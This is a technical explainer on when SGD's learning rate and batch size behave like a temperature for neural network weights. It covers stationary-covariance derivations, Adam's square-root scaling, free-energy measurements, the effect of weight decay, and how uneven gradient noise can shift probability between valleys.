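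Below T ≈ 0.0001 the average energy began to level off. The team compared weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sets of weights that point in the same direction. The similarity was close to 1 for weights from the same chain and about 0.63 for weights from chains with different starting points. The chains had stayed near their starting solutions, so the levelling off reflects a frozen sampler and can't be taken as a property of the posterior.

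A switch at these low temperatures remains possible. Zambon and colleagues pulled several solutions towards each other and found a compact central region of low energy. Warmer chains did not enter it, and the team suggests that its volume is too small. A phase that dominates only at low temperatures would also have low energy and a small volume, but nobody can tell from these chains whether this region is such a phase. With 200 examples instead of 1,800, the chains didn't freeze at any temperature tested, and there was no jump in energy either.

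### Components of a language model

Ji and colleagues ran the largest of these sweeps, on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They varied the weights of one attention head or MLP at a time and kept the rest of the model fixed. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLPs process each token separately. The loss was the distance between the altered model's predictions and the original's on strings of nested brackets, so the trained weights are an exact minimum with L* = 0. A bell-curve prior of radius r kept the samples near these weights.

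The sweep covered 630 combinations of seven components, six training checkpoints, three radii and five inverse temperatures from 100 to 1,000,000. Each combination had four chains, and 405 combinations passed the tests for convergence of the loss. Most of the failures were at the two coldest temperatures, or at the largest radius for MLPs, where the samples moved far enough to change the model's predictions noticeably.

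In Ji and colleagues' results, the expected loss divided by T did not level off at λ, the value it should approach once the formula L* + λT applies. At the two smaller radii and inverse temperatures up to 10,000, where the chains passed their tests, the ratio grew in proportion to 1/T. The expected loss itself was therefore hardly changing, and the prior still determined where the samples were. At inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above, the samples seemed to contract towards the bottom of the valley, but the chains failed their tests, and Ji and colleagues describe this regime as "indicated rather than resolved".

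The sweep shows the start of a gradual crossover from the prior to the valley, but no switch of phase. The design could hardly have revealed a move to a distant phase, because the prior tied the samples to the trained weights.

For the colder settings, Ji and colleagues calculated the expected loss for a purely bowl-shaped valley, using the measured curvatures of all 144 components. The ratio of expected loss to T still had no plateau. As the temperature fell a hundredfold at the cold end, the ratio grew roughly as (1/T)^0.6, because directions with smaller and smaller curvature began to contribute. The expected loss therefore falls roughly as T^0.4, so cooling by a factor of ten reduces it by a factor of about 2.5, compared with ten for a fixed λ.

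## When does learning rate over batch size act as a temperature?

The samplers in these sweeps draw weights from exp(−L/T) by design. SGD follows a different rule, so it has a temperature only if its noise happens to produce the same distribution. In the simplest case it does, with a temperature proportional to η/B.

### From the update rule to a temperature

Let x be the distance of the weights from the bottom of a valley. Near the bottom the gradient of the loss is Hx, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. With many weights, the one-weight update given earlier becomes

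x ← x − ηHx − ηξ

The term −ηHx is a drift towards the bottom. The minibatch error ξ has covariance C/B, where C is the covariance of single-example gradients, because averaging over B independent examples divides the covariance by B.

Each step changes the covariance Σ of x in two ways. The drift shrinks it to (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH), and the noise adds η²C/B. When the two effects balance, Σ stays the same from one step to the next, which requires

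HΣ + ΣH − ηHΣH = (η/B)C

For small η the third term is negligible, and what remains is the stationary-covariance equation:

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reach the same equation through continuous time. They replace the separate steps with a stochastic differential equation, which describes weights that drift and diffuse without pause:

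dw = −η∇L dt + (η/√B) C^(1/2) dW

Here ∇L is the gradient, and dW is an increment of Brownian motion, the random walk of a particle in a fluid. In a bowl-shaped valley, the long-run distribution of this process is a bell curve with covariance Σ.

Now suppose that the noise has the same strength c in every direction, so that C = cI. The solution is Σ = (ηc/2B)H⁻¹. The density of the bell curve is then proportional to exp(−½xᵀHx × 2B/(ηc)), and ½xᵀHx is the height of the loss above the valley floor. So the stationary distribution is exp(−L/T), with

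T = ηc/(2B)

If the noise is isotropic and constant everywhere, the continuous equation gives exp(−L/T) for a loss of any shape. This generality matters because a single bowl has only one phase, and a transition needs two. The trade-off between loss and λ governs SGD only if the noise is equally strong in both phases and in the region between them.

### What the formula assumes

The learning rate η must be small compared with 1/h, where h is the curvature in a given direction. The term the formula neglects multiplies the variance in that direction by 1/(1 − ηh/2), so the variance is 11% larger than predicted at ηh = 0.2 and twice as large at ηh = 1. At ηh = 2, the stability limit of plain gradient descent, there is no stationary distribution. A large learning rate therefore gives the sharpest directions a higher effective temperature than the others, even when the noise is isotropic.

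The run must also have reached equilibrium. Within a valley, the jitter takes roughly 1/(ηh) steps to adjust in a direction with curvature h. At η = 0.1, that is 10 steps for h = 1 and 10,000 steps for h = 0.001. Moves between valleys are far slower because, as Mandt and colleagues note, escape time typically grows exponentially with barrier height. For a barrier of height 5T, the escape time contains a factor of e⁵, or about 150. After a tenfold cut in η, the same barrier has height 50T, and the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A cut that makes a new phase more probable in the posterior can therefore make it practically unreachable for the run, unless a path without a barrier leads there.

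The last assumption is that the gradient noise is Gaussian, constant and isotropic. Averaging over many examples makes Gaussian noise plausible, and the noise is closer to constant in a small region around a minimum, but in neural networks it is usually far from isotropic.

One prediction survives without isotropy. The thermal loss is the average of ½xᵀHx, which equals half the trace of HΣ (the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). Taking the trace of the stationary-covariance equation gives

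thermal loss = η × trace(C) / (4B)

With isotropic noise and d weights, the thermal loss is (d/2) × T, the λT of a regular valley. But the thermal loss is proportional to η/B for any constant C. A loss that falls linearly with the final learning rate, as in the GPT-2 runs of Liu and colleagues, is therefore not evidence that the weights follow exp(−L/T).

### Which posterior would SGD match?

A tempered posterior has 1/T = nβ. Setting the two temperatures equal gives

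nβ = 2B/(ηc)

With B = 128, η = 0.1 and c = 1, the right side is 2,560. For a training set of n = 50,000 examples, SGD would match a posterior at β ≈ 0.05, about twenty times hotter than the ordinary one. A tenfold cut in η raises 1/T to 25,600 and β to about 0.5. β would reach 1 at η ≈ 0.005.

Momentum, a common variant of SGD in which each update also carries over a fraction m of the previous one, raises the temperature. Mandt and colleagues show that it multiplies Σ by 1/(1 − m) without changing the shape of the stationary distribution. At the usual m = 0.9, the temperature is ten times higher, so the example above would start at β ≈ 0.005.

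The value c = 1 is only an illustration, and β depends on it as strongly as on η. If the trace of C is 100 in a network with ten million weights, the average noise per weight is 0.00001, which puts 1/T at 256 million and β at about 5,000. η and B alone therefore don't determine whether SGD is hotter or colder than the ordinary posterior. The ratio of two temperatures in the same run is more reliable, provided c stays the same.

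The formula for T does not contain n, so at a constant learning rate SGD stays at the same temperature however many examples it has seen, while an ordinary posterior keeps narrowing. The difference is largest in single-pass training, where every example is new. Over the last tenth of such a run, n grows by about 11%. If η falls tenfold over the same period, so does T, and on a logarithmic scale that fall is about 22 times as large as the growth in n. If one phase replaced another during that decay, and if the posterior picture applied at all, the cooling would be a much more likely cause than the extra examples.

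### Tests in small models

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on three regression problems: predicting wine ratings (from 11 features), a property of proteins (from 8), and whether a pixel shows skin (from 3). The data sets had between 4,898 and 245,057 examples. For each problem, they calculated the learning rate at which SGD should come closest to the ordinary posterior, which is 2Bd/(n × trace(C)). This amounts to setting T = 1/n with c equal to the average noise per weight.

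In these models, the measured covariance of the weights agreed very well with the stationary-covariance equation for Σ. The SGD distribution matched the posterior much less closely, and a single temperature described it poorly. With a single learning rate, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the SGD distribution to the posterior, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was about 1,001 on the protein data and 18.7 on the wine data. Replacing that learning rate with a matrix proportional to C⁻¹, which cancels the differences in noise between directions, reduced the divergence to 1.8 and 0.7, respectively.

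A visual comparison can hide such errors. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, a set of worked notes, fits the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve to 200 draws, with B = 10 and η = 0.1, so that T = 1/n. The notes call the cloud of SGD weights an excellent match to the posterior. But the gradient noise is twice as strong in the log standard deviation as in the mean, so the stationary-covariance equation gives the log standard deviation about twice its posterior variance.

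In some models, the distribution SGD reaches is completely different from the posterior. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes a solvable case where SGD ends up on a line in weight space, while the posterior spreads over the whole space.

### Raising the batch size instead

If only the ratio η/B matters, a tenfold larger batch should cool SGD as much as a tenfold smaller learning rate. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) tested this on image classifiers in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*. Measured per pass through the data, the training and test curves were usually the same as with learning-rate decay, and the runs needed fewer updates. They reported this for plain SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. They also changed the momentum m while keeping B proportional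 to 1/(1 − m). This scaling fits the factor in Mandt and colleagues' formula, but test accuracy fell slightly.

Raising B leaves η unchanged, so it does not let the weights settle in narrower valleys than before. When a larger batch reproduces the loss drop, the drop did not require a shorter step. This is evidence against the version of reading (c) in which the shorter step itself changes the solution. It does not distinguish reading (a) from reading (b), because lower noise causes the drop in both.

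The substitution also doesn't prove that SGD has a temperature. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument for the substitution that doesn't use a stationary distribution. To first order in η, two steps with learning rate η/2 and batch size B move the weights by the same average amount as one step with learning rate η and batch size 2B. The random part of the move has covariance η²C/(2B) in both cases, and both use the same 2B examples. The two schedules should therefore give similar loss curves for any smooth loss and any shape of noise, even if the run is far from equilibrium.

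Meterez and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument for linear regression with noisy labels. They compare two runs that see the same number of examples per stage. One run halves η after each stage, and the other doubles B. At the end of each stage, the two runs' expected losses on new data agree up to a constant factor. The theorem requires a small learning rate and assumes that the loss is within a constant multiple of the label noise by the end of the first stage.

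### Why Adam gives roughly η/√B

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. The size comes from two sources, the true gradient and the minibatch noise. When the noise dominates, the typical size is about √(c/B), so Adam behaves like SGD with the rescaled learning rate

η′ = η√(B/c)

Putting η′ in place of η in T = ηc/(2B) gives

T = ½η√(c/B)

Raising B lowers the noise in the gradient, but Adam then divides by a smaller number and takes larger steps, which undoes part of the cooling. Halving the temperature therefore requires either halving η or making the batch four times larger. The formula is a simplification because Adam keeps a separate estimate for each weight, so each weight has its own c.

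Two derivations of continuous-time equations for adaptive optimisers support square-root scaling. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that η should grow as √B, and confirmed the rule in vision and language models. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives the same rule in one of two limiting cases. In the other, the true gradient still contributes to the number that Adam divides by.

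Meterez and colleagues' Seesaw schedule relies on the same scaling. Where an ordinary schedule would halve η, Seesaw divides it by √2 and doubles B. This halves η/√B, so the temperature follows the original schedule. The rescaled rate η′ stays constant, so in terms of plain SGD, Seesaw lowers the temperature only by increasing the batch size.

The team trained language models with 150, 300 and 600 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, comparing Seesaw with a cosine schedule. They ran each model at about its critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch needs more data to reach the same loss. The final validation losses of the two schedules differed by less than 0.001 in all three models, and Seesaw needed about 36% fewer steps. With batches of 1,024 sequences, four times the smallest model's critical size and twice the middle one's, Seesaw's final loss was about 0.01 higher. The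 gap grew when the team raised the smallest model's batch to 8,192.

A plausible cause of the failure is that a very large batch leaves little noise, so the number that Adam divides by no longer shrinks as B grows. A schedule based on the plain SGD rule, η/B, did even worse, although one might expect that rule to apply once this number stops shrinking. Meterez and colleagues offer a one-dimensional explanation. If the optimiser divides an exact gradient by its own size, every step has the same length, and the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum forever. A larger batch can't help, because there is no noise to remove. Only a smaller η brings the weight closer to the minimum. The remaining jitter doesn't come from noise, so neither η/B nor η/√B is a temperature in this regime.

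Equal values of η/√B can also give different results. Quadrupling B at fixed η lowers T as much as halving η does, but it also doubles η′ each time, until the steps become unstable. Meterez and colleagues predicted this instability and found that such aggressive schedules did worse than the baseline. They object similarly to a 2025 proposal by Merrill and colleagues to double B and multiply η by √2 at each stage. That rule also doubles η′ each time, and it doesn't cool the run because η/√B stays constant.

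### Measuring the temperature instead of assuming it

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, start from the behaviour of trained networks and ask which temperature would fit it. They use a standard fact from physics. Let U be the average loss of a distribution over weights and S its entropy, which measures how widely the weights spread. Among all distributions, exp(−L/T) is the one that minimises

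F = U − TS

This is the free energy as physicists define it. At equilibrium, dividing it by T gives minus the logarithm of the total weight, which is the free energy used in the earlier sections.

A small change in temperature then changes U and S by amounts whose ratio is T, so T = dU/dS. We can check this for a single phase, where the average loss U is L* + λT and the entropy S is λ log T plus a constant. Then dU/dT = λ and dS/dT = λ/T, so their ratio is T. If we can measure U and S at several learning rates, we can compute a temperature from the ratio of their changes without knowing the gradient noise.

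The team trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a narrow version of each network, too small to fit every training example, and a wide version that could fit them all. Every run used a batch size of 128 and one of 28 fixed learning rates between 0.00001 and 1, and lasted up to 1.6 million steps. After every step, the team rescaled the weights to a fixed length. They estimated S from the distances between 1,000 sets of weights taken from the same run.

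In the narrow, underparameterised networks, the loss and the entropy both settled at levels that rose with η, and the temperature dU/dS rose steadily too. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this held from η = 0.00018 to η = 0.01. At each temperature assigned to a learning rate in this range, F was lowest for that learning rate. At smaller rates the runs had not settled, and at much larger ones the weights moved almost at random over the whole sphere.

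The wide, overparameterised networks behaved the same way at moderate learning rates, between 0.001 and about 0.005 for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At lower rates they did not settle, and both loss and entropy kept falling. For these runs, Sadrtdinov and colleagues computed dU/dS from the changes over training time and found that it decayed towards zero. They describe this as a sharp phase transition to zero temperature.

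Their explanation is that a network able to fit every example has no gradient noise at a perfect fit, because each example's gradient is zero there. In a narrow network, the gradients of single examples cancel at the minimum but are not zero. The measurements fit this explanation only partly. In the wide convolutional network, the minibatch gradients shrank roughly as the 0.78th power of the full gradient, whereas the theory requires the two to shrink in proportion. The exponent approached 1 when the training set was smaller. With all 50,000 images, the network may therefore not be truly overparameterised, and its temperature could still level off above zero. The team says that testing this would take an impractical number of steps.

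In an underparameterised network, learning-rate decay lowers the temperature of the weights but keeps it positive. In an overparameterised network, cutting η below some threshold can send the temperature towards zero, which η/B would not predict. Large language models are usually underparameterised, because their training data are too large to memorise. The "phase transition" in overparameterised networks also differs from the temperature transition of a posterior, because it happens when the noise disappears near a perfect fit and does not involve exchanging loss for λ at a fixed temperature.

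The evidence that SGD follows exp(−L/T) is weaker than the smooth temperature curves suggest. In a bowl-shaped valley with any constant noise covariance C, the thermal loss is proportional to η and the entropy is (d/2) × log η plus a constant. The ratio dU/dS is then η × trace(C)/(2Bd), which rises steadily with η even when the noise is very uneven. F also passes the test, because the team could compare it only across distributions that SGD produced at other learning rates. The experiments show that one can assign SGD a consistent average temperature, but a distribution with a different shape from exp(−L/T) could have given the same result.

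They also don't test the role of B, since every run used the same batch size. Because each entropy estimate comes from a single run, it describes only the region that run explored. It can't show whether SGD divides its time between separate phases the way a posterior divides its probability.

### When weight decay sets the temperature

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so doubling all the weights feeding into such a layer does not change the output. The output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and its length r affects only the speed of learning. If r doubles, the gradient halves, and a step of a given size perpendicular to the vector turns it through half the angle. The effective learning rate is therefore η/r². The free-energy experiments held r fixed for this reason.

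In ordinary training r changes. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls r down. Random steps push it up, because a sideways step always makes the vector a little longer. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics …*, calculate where the two balance. Let δ be the strength of the weight decay and σ² the variance of the minibatch gradient in each direction at r = 1, which is c/B in the notation used here. Then r settles where

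r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2δ)

Substituting η/r² for η in the formula for T gives

T = √(ηδσ²/(2(d − 1)))

Temperature now scales with the square root of the product of learning rate and weight decay. Once r has settled, a tenfold cut in η lowers T by a factor of about 3.2.

The formulas imply that T falls tenfold immediately after a sudden cut in the learning rate, because r has not yet changed. T then rises by a factor of about 3.2 as r shrinks towards its new balance. This adjustment takes on the order of 1/(4ηδ) steps, which is 50,000 steps for η = 0.01 after the cut and δ = 0.0005. A short decay at the end of training would finish before T had risen much.

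Sadrtdinov and colleagues point out that these relations have the form of the ideal gas law, pressure × volume = R × T. Weight decay corresponds to pressure, r²/2 to volume, and R is (d − 1)/2. They tested the relations in a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each combination of η and δ. The measured r followed the formula closely except when η and δ were both large. The theory also predicts that the entropy's response to log η should exceed its response to log δ by (d − 1)/2, and the measurements agreed to within about 3%.

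That agreement supports the idea that η and δ control the noise through their product. It doesn't establish the distribution exp(−L/T), because any distribution over directions that depends only on ηδ gives the same entropy prediction when combined with the formula for r. The variance σ² also changed between settings, although the theory treats it as constant. At δ = 0.1, the temperature calculated from the measured σ² fell as η rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, and then rose again.

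For real networks, the team no longer treats the training loss as the energy. They use another function of the weights instead, which depends on both the loss and the gradient noise and has a known formula only in special cases such as linear regression. Lowering η would then cool a distribution whose most probable weights need not be those with the lowest loss.

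## What does uneven gradient noise change?

In a neural network, minibatch noise is usually far stronger in some directions of weight space than in others. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, each direction therefore has its own temperature. These differences can't be detected from the loss, because the thermal loss, (η/4B) × trace(C), depends on the noise only through its total over all directions.

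### Same loss, different distributions

The stationary-covariance equation, HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C, gives more detail when we read it one direction at a time. Along an axis of the valley with curvature hᵢ and noise variance Cᵢᵢ, the variance of the jitter is

Σᵢᵢ = ηCᵢᵢ / (2Bhᵢ)

Under exp(−L/T) this variance would be T/hᵢ. The direction therefore behaves as if its temperature were

Tᵢ = ηCᵢᵢ / (2B)

and the thermal loss is half the sum of these temperatures.

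In a valley with H = diag(100, 1), the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in the other. With η = 0.001 and B = 100, if C = I, both directions have temperature 0.000005, and the weights spread ten times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one. If C = H, the temperature is 0.0005 in the steep direction and 0.000005 in the flat one. The weights then spread equally far in both directions, with a standard deviation of about 0.0022, so their distribution doesn't show which direction is steeper.

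Isotropic noise with C = 50.5 × I has the same trace as C = H, so the two produce the same thermal loss at every learning rate, but their distributions are very different. A point 0.0022 from the bottom in the steep direction and a point 0.022 from the bottom in the flat direction both have a loss about 0.00025 above the minimum. Isotropic noise gives a distribution proportional to exp(−L/T), so the two points are equally probable. With C = H, the first is about 3 × 10²¹ times as probable as the second.

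### How noise follows curvature

Linear regression produces gradient noise proportional to curvature. The gradient for one example is its prediction error times its input vector. If the errors have variance σ² and don't depend on the inputs, averaging the squared gradients gives C = σ²H. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that in kernel regression, which is linear regression on transformed inputs, the noise variance in any direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction, up to constant factors.

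*Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) reports an early measurement in neural networks. In small image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank of C was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. In the other directions, the noise was practically zero, and so was the temperature. The exact percentage is less informative than it seems, because it depends on the threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. The rank of C also can't exceed the number of training examples, so a network with many more weights than examples always has a low rank relative to its number of weights.

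*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) compared C and H in trained image classifiers to measure how the noise varies with curvature. Within one fully connected layer, the noise variance along the 1,000 most sharply curved directions closely followed a power law, Cᵢᵢ ∝ hᵢ^γ. The exponent γ was close to 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If one direction curves 100 times as sharply as another, its temperature is 100 times as high at γ = 1 and about 630 times as high at γ = 1.4.

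The exponent varied with the layer, the batch size and the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues derive bounds of 1 and 2 for it near a minimum, assuming each example's loss curves upward there. They expect similar behaviour in other architectures, including transformers, but with different exponents.

There is less evidence from language models. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) compared gradients with curvature in a LLaMA-type model with 120 million parameters. Within single weight matrices, the directions with the largest gradients mostly covered the directions with the greatest curvature. This supports the idea that noise aligns with curvature, but it doesn't give an exponent.

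### A different energy and a circulating flow

If the weights don't follow exp(−L/T), they may still follow exp(−Φ/T) for some other function Φ. Chaudhari and Soatto write the stationary distribution of SGD in this form, with T = η/(2B), and show that it minimises the free energy

average of Φ − (η/2B) × entropy

Φ equals the loss L, up to a constant factor, only if the noise is isotropic. In the example with C = H, Φ is ½|x|², a round bowl, even though the loss forms a narrow valley.

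The free-energy statement is partly true by definition, because any distribution minimises a free energy of this kind if we define Φ as −T times the logarithm of its density. Comparing Φ with L is more useful, because it shows that the weights SGD visits most often need not be those with the lowest loss.

Uneven noise can also keep probability flowing around closed loops after the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. With uniform isotropic noise, the stationary distribution has no net flow, so moves between any two neighbouring points are equally frequent in both directions, a property called detailed balance. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course on Gaussian processes and feature learning, derives detailed balance together with the distribution exp(−L/T).

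*The Brownian gyrator* (Filliger and Reimann, 2007) analyses a particle in a two-dimensional bowl with different temperatures along two perpendicular axes. Suppose there is noise only along the horizontal axis, and the bowl is tilted relative to that axis. When the particle is on the axis to the right of the centre, the slope pushes it, say, upward, and when it is to the left, the slope pushes it downward. No vertical noise opposes these pushes, so the particle goes around the centre in one direction.

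For equal friction along both axes, they find an average torque, which measures the strength of the rotation, of

(T₁ − T₂)(h₁ − h₂) sin(2α) / (h₁ + h₂)

where α is the angle between the axes of the noise and those of the bowl. The rotation vanishes if the temperatures are equal, if the bowl is round, or if the axes coincide. The axes coincide in both of the examples above, so even C = H, with its temperature ratio of 100, causes no circulation. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes the same system and traces the circulation to the mismatch between the two sets of axes.

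Rotating the uneven noise by 45 degrees while keeping the valley fixed makes the noise variance 50.5 along both axes of the valley, so both directional temperatures equal 0.00025. The trace of C and the thermal loss don't change. But the two coordinates are now correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.19, and the formula gives a torque of about 97 × η/(2B), close to its largest possible value for these temperatures. Measuring the loss and the temperature along each axis is therefore not enough to rule out a steady flow.

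In neural networks, the noise and curvature axes seem to roughly coincide. Zhang and colleagues found that in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the noise in different curvature directions was about 0.07, compared with about 0.2 when they rotated the noise at random. The circulation is therefore probably weaker than it would be for randomly oriented noise, although some correlations remained, especially with the steepest directions.

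Chaudhari and Soatto looked for loops directly. They trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each epoch. The weights oscillated slowly and stayed correlated over long periods, which they interpret as a sign of circulation. Slow relaxation is a simpler explanation. At their learning rate of 0.001, the weights take about a million steps to relax along a direction with curvature 0.001, so they would show large, slow fluctuations and long correlations in that direction even without circulation.

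The paper also gives an example in which the weights circle a saddle point instead of settling in either of two valleys. The construction adds a rotating force to the loss gradient, so the total force is no longer the gradient of any loss. The example is a valid stochastic process, but it doesn't show that SGD on a real loss would behave this way.

### A temperature that depends on the landscape

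Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, measured a separate temperature for each direction. They defined it as half the learning rate times the variance of the minibatch gradient in that direction, which is the Tᵢ above. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST and studied the 2,500 weights between those layers. The temperature was higher in steeper directions and at points further from the minimum. It also fell along with the loss during training.

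If gradient noise falls with the loss, SGD cools even at a constant learning rate, and cutting η cools it further. Two runs with the same η and B can then have different temperatures because one has reached a lower loss.

Feng and Tu found a second departure from equilibrium. Under the equilibrium distribution exp(−L/T), weights vary more in flat directions than in steep ones. In their network, the weights varied more in the steeper directions, and their variance was roughly proportional to the inverse fourth power of the valley's width. They report the same inverse relation for other networks, for CIFAR-10, and for SGD with momentum and Adam.

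Feng and Tu measured the variance over only ten epochs, so this result is weaker evidence about the stationary distribution than it appears to be. Their explanation assumes that the weights have had little time to drift back towards the minimum. Over such a short window, the spread depends mostly on the strength of the noise, whereas the stationary spread also depends on how strongly the gradient pulls the weights back. The equation for Σᵢᵢ gives a stationary variance proportional to hᵢ^(γ−1), which is the same in every direction at γ = 1. At γ = 1.4, it is about six times larger in a direction with 100 times the curvature. A much weaker inverse relation than the one Feng and Tu measured could therefore survive in the long run for cross-entropy.

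### Cooling into the higher valley

Uneven noise can also change which valley holds most of the probability. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss has two valleys, A and B, separated by a barrier. The bottom of A is 1.0 below the top of the barrier and the bottom of B is 0.6 below it, so B has the higher loss. The local noise level D(w) is the learning rate η times the gradient noise variance C(w), divided by twice the batch size. D(w) is 0.2 in valley A and 0.1 in valley B.

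In one dimension there is no room to circulate, so the net flow must be zero everywhere. Setting it to zero in the stationary equation that Chaudhari and Soatto use gives, for a density ρ,

L′ρ + (Dρ)′ = 0

where the prime is the slope with respect to w. The solution is

ρ(w) ∝ (1/D) × exp(−∫ L′/D dw)

If D is constant, this is exp(−L/D), the usual form. If D varies, the slope at each point is weighted by 1/D, so the same rise in L is harder to cross where the noise is weak.

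The ratio depth/D is 1.0/0.2 = 5 for valley A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for valley B. If both valleys have the same curvature at the bottom, the probability of each is proportional to exp(depth/D)/√D. This is about 332 for A and 1,276 for B, so B has 79% of the probability despite its higher loss.

The table shows what happens as the noise falls, treating both valleys as bowls. The expected loss is the height above the bottom of valley A.

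| Noise in A and B | Share of B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 79% | 0.38 |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 91% | 0.39 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 in both | 12% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 in both | 2% | 0.06 |
| 0.02 in both | under 0.1% | 0.01 |

Cooling moves the probability into the valley with the lowest loss when the noise is equal, but into the higher valley when the noise is uneven, so the expected loss rises. Under exp(−L/T), the expected loss always falls as T falls. At very low noise, nearly all the probability is in the valley with the largest ratio of depth to noise level. In this example, that valley is B whenever its noise is below 0.12. At exactly 0.12, the two ratios are equal and B keeps about 56% of the probability however far both noise levels fall.

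This trade-off also differs from the one between loss and λ. In a posterior, the advantage of a roomier valley grows only logarithmically as T falls, so the posterior eventually favors the valley with lower loss. With uneven gradient noise, the advantage of the less noisy valley grows in proportion to 1/T, and further cooling may never reverse it.

Even if the noise covariance C is the same everywhere, the noise along the path between the valleys can be stronger in A than in B. This happens if the only path has a corner at the top of the barrier, so that it climbs out of A along a noisy direction and descends into B along a quiet one.

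After a large cut in η, a single run would probably stay in whichever valley it occupies, as with isotropic noise. Any preference for the quieter valley would have to develop before the cut, while η is still large.

Nobody has measured whether real networks have pairs of valleys like these. Noise rises with curvature, which favours flatter valleys because they are less noisy. Noise also rises with loss, which works in the opposite direction by making higher-loss valleys noisier. The example shows what uneven noise can do, but real networks may not behave this way.

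### Noise that vanishes at zero loss

Zhang and colleagues point out that C can't be strictly proportional to H, because the two have different units. Doubling the loss function doubles H but quadruples C. The factor between them must therefore scale like the loss, and squared error shows why. If L is half the average squared error, the average squared error is 2L, and the argument for linear regression gives approximately

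C = 2L × H

The noise then disappears if the network fits every example exactly.

Putting this C into the formula for the thermal loss gives an equation with L on both sides:

L = L* + (η/2B) × trace(H) × L

where L* is the loss at the bottom of the valley. Writing a for η × trace(H)/(2B), the solution is

L = L* / (1 − a)

which is valid as long as a is below 1.

Suppose the valley has 100 directions of curvature 1, and B = 10, so that a = 5η. With L* = 0.01, the loss settles at 0.02 for η = 0.1 and at 0.0105 for η = 0.01, so cutting the learning rate removes most of the thermal loss, as usual. With L* = 0, the loss goes to zero at both learning rates, so the cut has no thermal loss to remove. Above η = 0.2, the loss has no steady level in either case, because the noise grows faster than the slope can pull the weights back.

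With L* = 0, lowering η past 0.2 therefore makes the weights stop wandering without limit and settle exactly at the minimum. The change is sharp, but it involves only one valley and no trade-off between loss and λ. It may be related to the sudden fall to zero temperature that Sadrtdinov and colleagues found in networks that can fit all their examples.

Measurements differ on how much the noise falls during training. Chaudhari and Soatto found almost the same spectrum of noise strengths at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, and concluded that the noise is nearly constant. Feng and Tu found that the noise fell with the loss. The amount of noise left probably depends on how closely the network fits its examples, so results from small image classifiers may not apply to a language model that sees most of its data once.

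### Why the optimiser matters too

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, ask when lowering the learning rate at the end of training helps at all. They find that the answer depends jointly on the noise and the optimiser. In their model, the loss is a bowl, and the variance of the gradient noise is

σ₀² + σ₁² × (gradient)²

The σ₀² part is constant, while the rest vanishes at the minimum.

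Take a single weight with curvature h and no constant noise. One step of SGD multiplies the mean squared distance from the minimum by

(1 − ηh)² + η²σ₁²h²

With σ₁ = 0.5, the best learning rate is 0.8/h. This makes the factor 0.2, so each step removes 80% of the squared distance. A learning rate ten times smaller removes only 15%. The steps already shrink as the gradient shrinks, so reducing η below 0.8/h only slows SGD down.

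SignSGD behaves differently under the same noise. It uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by η, and researchers often study it as a simplified version of Adam. With normally distributed noise and σ₁ = 0.5, a step goes towards the minimum 97.7% of the time, whether the weight is at distance 1 or 0.01. Once the weight is within η of the minimum, a step towards it overshoots, and the mean squared distance settles at about 0.38η². The thermal loss is then about 0.19hη². Only a smaller learning rate can reduce this loss, and cutting the rate tenfold reduces the loss a hundredfold.

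When σ₀ is above zero, both optimisers benefit from decay. SGD's thermal loss is then about ησ₀²/4 per weight, whatever the weight's curvature. This agrees with the trace formula, because σ₀² is the minibatch noise variance, C/B.

Singh and colleagues confirmed the contrast in simulations of a bowl with 20 directions, tuning the starting learning rate separately for each schedule. With vanishing noise, decaying the learning rate over the last 95% of the run made SGD's final loss about 20 times higher than with no decay, but lowered signSGD's by a factor of about 1.7 million. After they added constant noise, the best decay lowered SGD's final loss by a factor of 3.5 and signSGD's by a factor of 1.2.

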